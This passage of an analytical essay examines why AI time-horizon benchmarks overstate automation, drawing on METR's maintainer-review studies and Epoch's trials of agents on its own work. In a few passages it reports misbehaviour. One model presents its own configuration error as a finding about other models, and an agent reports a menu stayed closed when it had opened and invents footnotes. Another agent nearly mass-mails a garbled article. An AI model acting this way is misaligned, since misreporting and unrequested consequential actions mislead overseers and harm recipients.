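Ho replies that many of these human failures had causes that don't apply to AI. Some people lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. METR mainly wanted successful attempts to time, so its pay scheme let contractors earn more by guessing quickly or abandoning a difficult task for the next one. Kwa and colleagues agree that the human horizon is artificially low. They would have expected it to be closer to eight hours, the longest they paid people to spend on a task.

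This reply is convincing about METR's human success rates, although nobody counted how many failures had these causes. It doesn't show that people are right 95% or 99% of the time in their jobs. People send emails with the wrong attachment, and their colleagues put up with it. A fair comparison would need employees' success rate on their own work, which METR's data can't provide.

Ho concludes only that requiring a higher success rate can shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold. Every curve in the table supports this at 95%. It is unclear how often work requires a 95% success rate.

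### When errors are cheap to check

Ho gives self-driving cars as the classic case of work that demands very high reliability. But he concedes that he doesn't know the right success rate in general, and that this weakens the argument.

A lot depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a worker lets an AI try a task, checks the result, and does the task from scratch if the AI has failed. If checking takes $c$ minutes and doing the task takes $t$, the worker spends $c+(1-p)t$ minutes on average. That is less than $t$ whenever

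$$p>\frac{c}{t}$$

In a small experiment in METR's original paper, AI models tried to fix problems in one of METR's own code repositories. The staff who maintained the code took 3.5 minutes on average to grade an attempt. At that rate, an AI is worth trying on a job that would take them 20 minutes if it succeeds 18% of the time, but on a five-minute job it has to succeed 70% of the time. The real figure for short jobs would be somewhat lower, since easier problems were quicker to grade, but checking still takes up a larger share of the time saved on shorter tasks. This helps explain why ten-minute tasks were not the first to be automated, even though AI is more reliable on them than on long ones.

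The calculation leaves out the time spent writing instructions and assumes that the worker catches every error. That assumption often fails for email. A clumsy sentence is easy to spot, but the sender won't notice that a draft misstates what a client agreed to last month unless they remember the agreement or look it up. If the AI sends emails that nobody has read, its errors go out uncorrected. Kwa thinks that some tasks, where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating. He also warns that halving the number of times a person has to step in may not halve their work, because a more capable AI will probably fail in more complicated ways.

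So Ho's argument is strong for work an AI does unsupervised but weak when the AI only produces a draft. An AI that writes usable drafts most of the time can save people effort long before anyone trusts it to send them without review.

### Passing the tests and finishing the job

These success rates also depend on how success is judged. METR scores its tasks automatically, but people who have to use the work are often stricter.

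METR's August 2025 *Research Update* measured the difference on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then ran the tests that the developers had written for their own solutions. The agent couldn't see these tests, and METR threw out attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online.

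The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time, close to the 43% or so that Ho's rule predicts for an agent with a one-hour horizon on tasks of this length. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the solutions and found that the project could accept none of them as submitted, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing solution up to standard, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on the whole task.

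Zero acceptances among only 15 solutions is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 18%. The reviewers worked for METR rather than the projects, both projects have unusually high standards, and the agent's setup was basic. Still, sampling error alone would not easily explain the drop from 38% to zero.

A larger study dealt with several of these weaknesses. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each solution. METR also included 47 human solutions that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so even good human work falls well short of 95% when a reviewer sees it once.

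After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that pass the benchmark's tests. On average, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Automatic tests can also reject solutions that work, which OpenAI notes may happen when the tests were written for one particular fix. But when METR had maintainers review solutions that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected one for only one of 27 problems.

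A stricter definition of success lowers the success rate at every task length, which makes a high threshold harder to reach. If maintainers reject half of the work that passes the tests, a model that passes 80% of the time produces acceptable work only about 40% of the time, so its 80% horizon on the tests is weak evidence of what a project can use.

It is unclear how far this applies to current models. The newest one in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that had led the field at release. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their code. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the rejected solutions, since a common complaint was that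 the code ignored the project's conventions, which regular contributors already know.

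## Missing context and tasks that cannot be separated

A coding agent that breaks a project's conventions may be able to follow them but not know what they are. Ho's third reason, that real tasks are bundled, applies this point to work in general, and he uses it to explain the case of email.

### Four emails

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho listed kinds of email he had received over the past year and what an AI would have lacked in handling each. When someone suggested a chat about a possible job, the AI wouldn't know whether he was interested or when he was free. When someone followed up on a conversation about a project, it wouldn't know what they had discussed. Ho thought it lacked the expertise to give feedback on one piece of work because the topic was so specific. Other people asked for advice about getting into Epoch's line of work, and an AI knows little about how Epoch works inside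 or what it is like for a human to do that research.

The request for feedback differs somewhat from the others because it depends on what Ho said over lunch, and improving the model won't give it access to that conversation. Missing expertise is a limit on the model's ability, which will often shrink as models improve.

An assistant could ask Ho whether he is interested in the job and write the email reply from his one-word answer. But he would still have to decide whether he wants the job, which is most of the work. Handing over the typing would save him perhaps a couple of minutes.

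Ho then asks what it would take to automate email fully. Giving an AI access to his calendar is easy, and OpenAI now advertises GPT-6 Astra as able to organise a user's calendar and draft summaries in their email. Giving it access to what people said to each other in person is much harder. Someone would have to set up equipment to record conversations regularly and deal with the security and privacy problems, and people would have to get used to having much of their daily lives recorded. The AI would also need to learn how Ho likes to write and what kinds of opportunities interest him. He thinks dependencies like these exist throughout the economy.

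Recording everything might not be enough. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis that in effect gives models such a recording. Models work on projects that would last several weeks, using thousands of scattered files that include Slack threads, emails and meeting transcripts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

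Meeting every criterion is a harsh standard, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Still, the result suggests that "the AI lacks context" covers two different problems. Sometimes nobody wrote the information down, so Ho's worries about privacy and social norms apply. In other cases the information is in a file, but the AI fails to find it or use it properly. A better model could fix that without anyone recording a conversation.

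### Why one-second tasks don't add up to an economy

Bundling also means that an AI can't necessarily do a long task by doing a series of shorter ones. If it could, as the idea of a time horizon seems to imply, an AI that could do every one-second task could in principle do every job in the economy, a second at a time. Ho calls this absurd. Splitting up a task makes the pieces depend heavily on context, and makes it hard to work out which steps were responsible for a good or bad result, a problem known as credit assignment.

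METR's example of a typical long task shows both difficulties. A programmer is debugging a complex system, and each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what the programmer has already tried. Changing a line of code may take a second, but knowing which line to change may depend on the previous three hours of work. An AI given only the final edit can't make the right change unless somebody tells it what the programmer learned in those hours, and deciding what to tell it is itself difficult.

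If the system still crashes after an hour, any of the 3,600 one-second steps might have caused it. An AI that got each step right 99.9% of the time, and could never repair a mistake, would complete fewer than 3% of such hours without an error. Real agents do notice and fix some of their mistakes, but to do that they have to keep track of the whole task, which the one-second argument was meant to avoid.

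The argument works better for jobs that split into independent pieces, such as a thousand separate maths problems. How much work splits this way is an empirical question. Ho asks how much tasks depend on context and how this changes with task length, but he has no data on either.

### Messy tasks and outside contractors

In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work harder than a typical test, such as novelty, limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. A task's messiness is the number of these features it has. The longer tasks in METR's suite, those from HCAST and RE-Bench, were fairly clean, with an average of 3.2 out of 16 and none above 8.

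Among tasks of the same length, AI did worse on the messier ones. But when Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner group, performance had improved at similar rates in both, with no sign of a plateau in the messier group. This is some evidence that messiness delays automation rather than blocking it, but it's limited because even the messier tasks were tidy by the standards of office work. Kwa and colleagues leave open whether progress is much slower on the tasks AI would have to do to replace a software engineer.

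The paper's small experiment on METR's own code repository gives more direct evidence about context, because Kwa and colleagues also compared how long different people took to fix the same problems. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A time horizon is therefore best read as the time a task takes someone without prior context.

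At those ratios, a job that takes an insider ten minutes would take an outsider between 50 minutes and three hours. Under Ho's rule, the odds of success equal the AI's time horizon divided by the task's length, so an AI with a one-hour horizon would succeed at such a job between 25% and 55% of the time. If those ratios are at all typical, the AI of spring 2025 was unreliable at insiders' ten-minute tasks even in software, its best domain.

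The same calculation with the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026 gives 90% to 97%. If missing context only made tasks longer, current models should be able to do most ten-minute jobs of this sort. The ratios come from a few issues in one repository, so none of these percentages is precise. A more basic problem is that extra time can't always make up for missing context. A contractor can learn an unfamiliar codebase by reading it, but can't find out that way what was said in a conversation nobody wrote down.

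Kwa and colleagues suggest that an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the missing context as new employees do, since they often settle in and become useful after about a month. That seems plausible for anything in documents. For the rest, the AI would have to sit in on meetings and talk to colleagues, which the company would have to allow.

METR later addressed the public misreading of its results. On the page of measurements it launched in February 2026, it says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The eight hours refer to how long a task would take a newcomer, not an established professional, and the tasks come mainly from software and related fields. Most jobs also don't consist of well-specified tasks that a computer can score, because they involve dealing with other people and pursuing results that are hard to measure.

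Ho had made the points about context and domains nine months earlier. He also stressed reliability, which METR leaves out of this answer and treats as a measurement issue elsewhere on the page. METR gives more weight to scoring, which Ho mentions only in a footnote on messiness. METR is probably right to do so, because a lot of AI-written code passed automatic tests and then failed human review.

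### Realistic tasks from many occupations

A benchmark that covered many occupations should have been a much better guide to automation if differences between domains were the main obstacle. OpenAI's GDPval was a serious attempt at such a benchmark. Hundreds of experts helped build its 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. Ho estimated in a February 2026 article for Epoch AI that just measuring human performance on them cost around $700,000.

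GPT-5.2 matched the experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark came out, and Ho thought Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better still. The economic effects stayed muted, so covering many domains had not closed the gap between benchmark results and automation. Ho argued that benchmark designers need tasks they can run quickly and often, so they choose clean tasks with a clear end. GDPval's tasks are realistic, but each one is self-contained because the person who built it has already decided what needs doing and gathered the material.

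This fits the idea that bundling matters, but GPT-5.2 was only about two months old when Ho wrote, and few companies could have reorganised much work around it by then. Slow adoption would have produced the same muted effects, which weakens the evidence. Self-contained tasks can also be hard for AI. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were self-contained, and agents failed at nearly all of them in late 2025.

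### Ho tries to hand over his own work

As an alternative to benchmarks, Ho picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done, mostly from his own work, to see whether AI could do them. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an agent to complete it, and counted the attempt as a success only if he would use the result in practice. The AI failed all three, and he then forecast when an AI would succeed on its first try.

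| Task | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of an economic model | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | 10% | mid-2028 |

The web interface belongs to GATE, Epoch's model of how AI automation could affect economic growth, which has more than forty parameters. Ho gave Claude Code the paper, the original web page with its documentation, and descriptions of the graphs he wanted. It produced a working site, but the site's predictions differed vastly from the real model's and it lacked features such as a mode for comparing scenarios. Claude Code couldn't consult the people who designed the model, but it had access to the equations and the finished site, so it failed mostly because it lacked ability, not context.

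Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article summarising how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He had already written his own version. He gave Claude the survey questions and results and pointed it to earlier articles for style. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions, although Claude had the full list. It also explained the forecasters' mistakes without any evidence.

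Ho then gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. Claude added graphs and links but introduced new errors, and the prose was still stilted. Ho concluded that he would rather rewrite the article from scratch. He attributes part of the failure to missing context about his preferences as a writer. That is a fair explanation for the style, but inaccuracies remained even after forty comments had given Claude a lot of context.

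Publishing needed the least context, and Ho calls most of it boring grunt work, but it went worst. In addition to the botched copying and invented footnotes, Claude at one point reported that a menu hadn't opened when Ho could see it open. ChatGPT's agent hovered the cursor over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

So missing context explains rather little of what went wrong in Ho's own trial. But the trial could hardly have tested his third reason, so this result doesn't refute it. To give a task to an agent, Ho had to separate it from the rest of his work and write instructions for it, which would have ruled out tasks such as writing an email that depends on a conversation at lunch last month.

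Ho expects AI to take longer to learn to write an article than to build the interface, though he finds the writing easier, for reasons other than missing context. Good writing is hard to measure, and coding is worth more to AI companies. By his count, the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000.

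### Epoch tests six models on its own work

By October 2026, Epoch had expanded Ho's trial to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new hire would. It had one attempt and no human help. Epoch judged the output against its requirements for an employee's work, and the score was the share of those requirements met.

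Hong and colleagues warn that the leading models' average of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may be meeting the easier requirements. Some failures had little to do with context. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

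*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round in November, again with six models graded by hand. None met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This 17-point gap is good evidence that benchmarks miss something that matters at work.

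The best result was in data center research, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This is a serious weakness when an AI works unsupervised, because it is unlikely to revise its work if it can't recognise something better.

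These results bear on two of Ho's forecasts. Interactive data tools resemble his web interface, and short research reports resemble his article, though he allowed two rounds of comments on the article and Epoch's October test allowed none. Nothing in the five areas closely matches publishing. Based on these tests, success on the interface or the article by the end of December looks unlikely, but the tests used different tasks and can't settle either forecast. Ho put the chances at only 10% and 5%, so failure by then would be weak evidence about his judgment, and the dates by which he gave even odds of success will be a better test.

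Another reason to be careful with the finding that no model passed any task is that Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation. It did so because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models master, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready.

Similarly, Ho expects that when AI takes over one of his tasks, he will spend the time on something else, which will become the new bottleneck. For example, Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by thinking up questions in advance. If Claude became better at that, the hard part would be following the conversation and asking good follow-up questions on the spot. Ho therefore doesn't expect to lose his job in early 2029, even though he gives AI even odds of managing all three tasks by about then. He thinks people who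 reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI will be able to do it will usually expect automation too soon.
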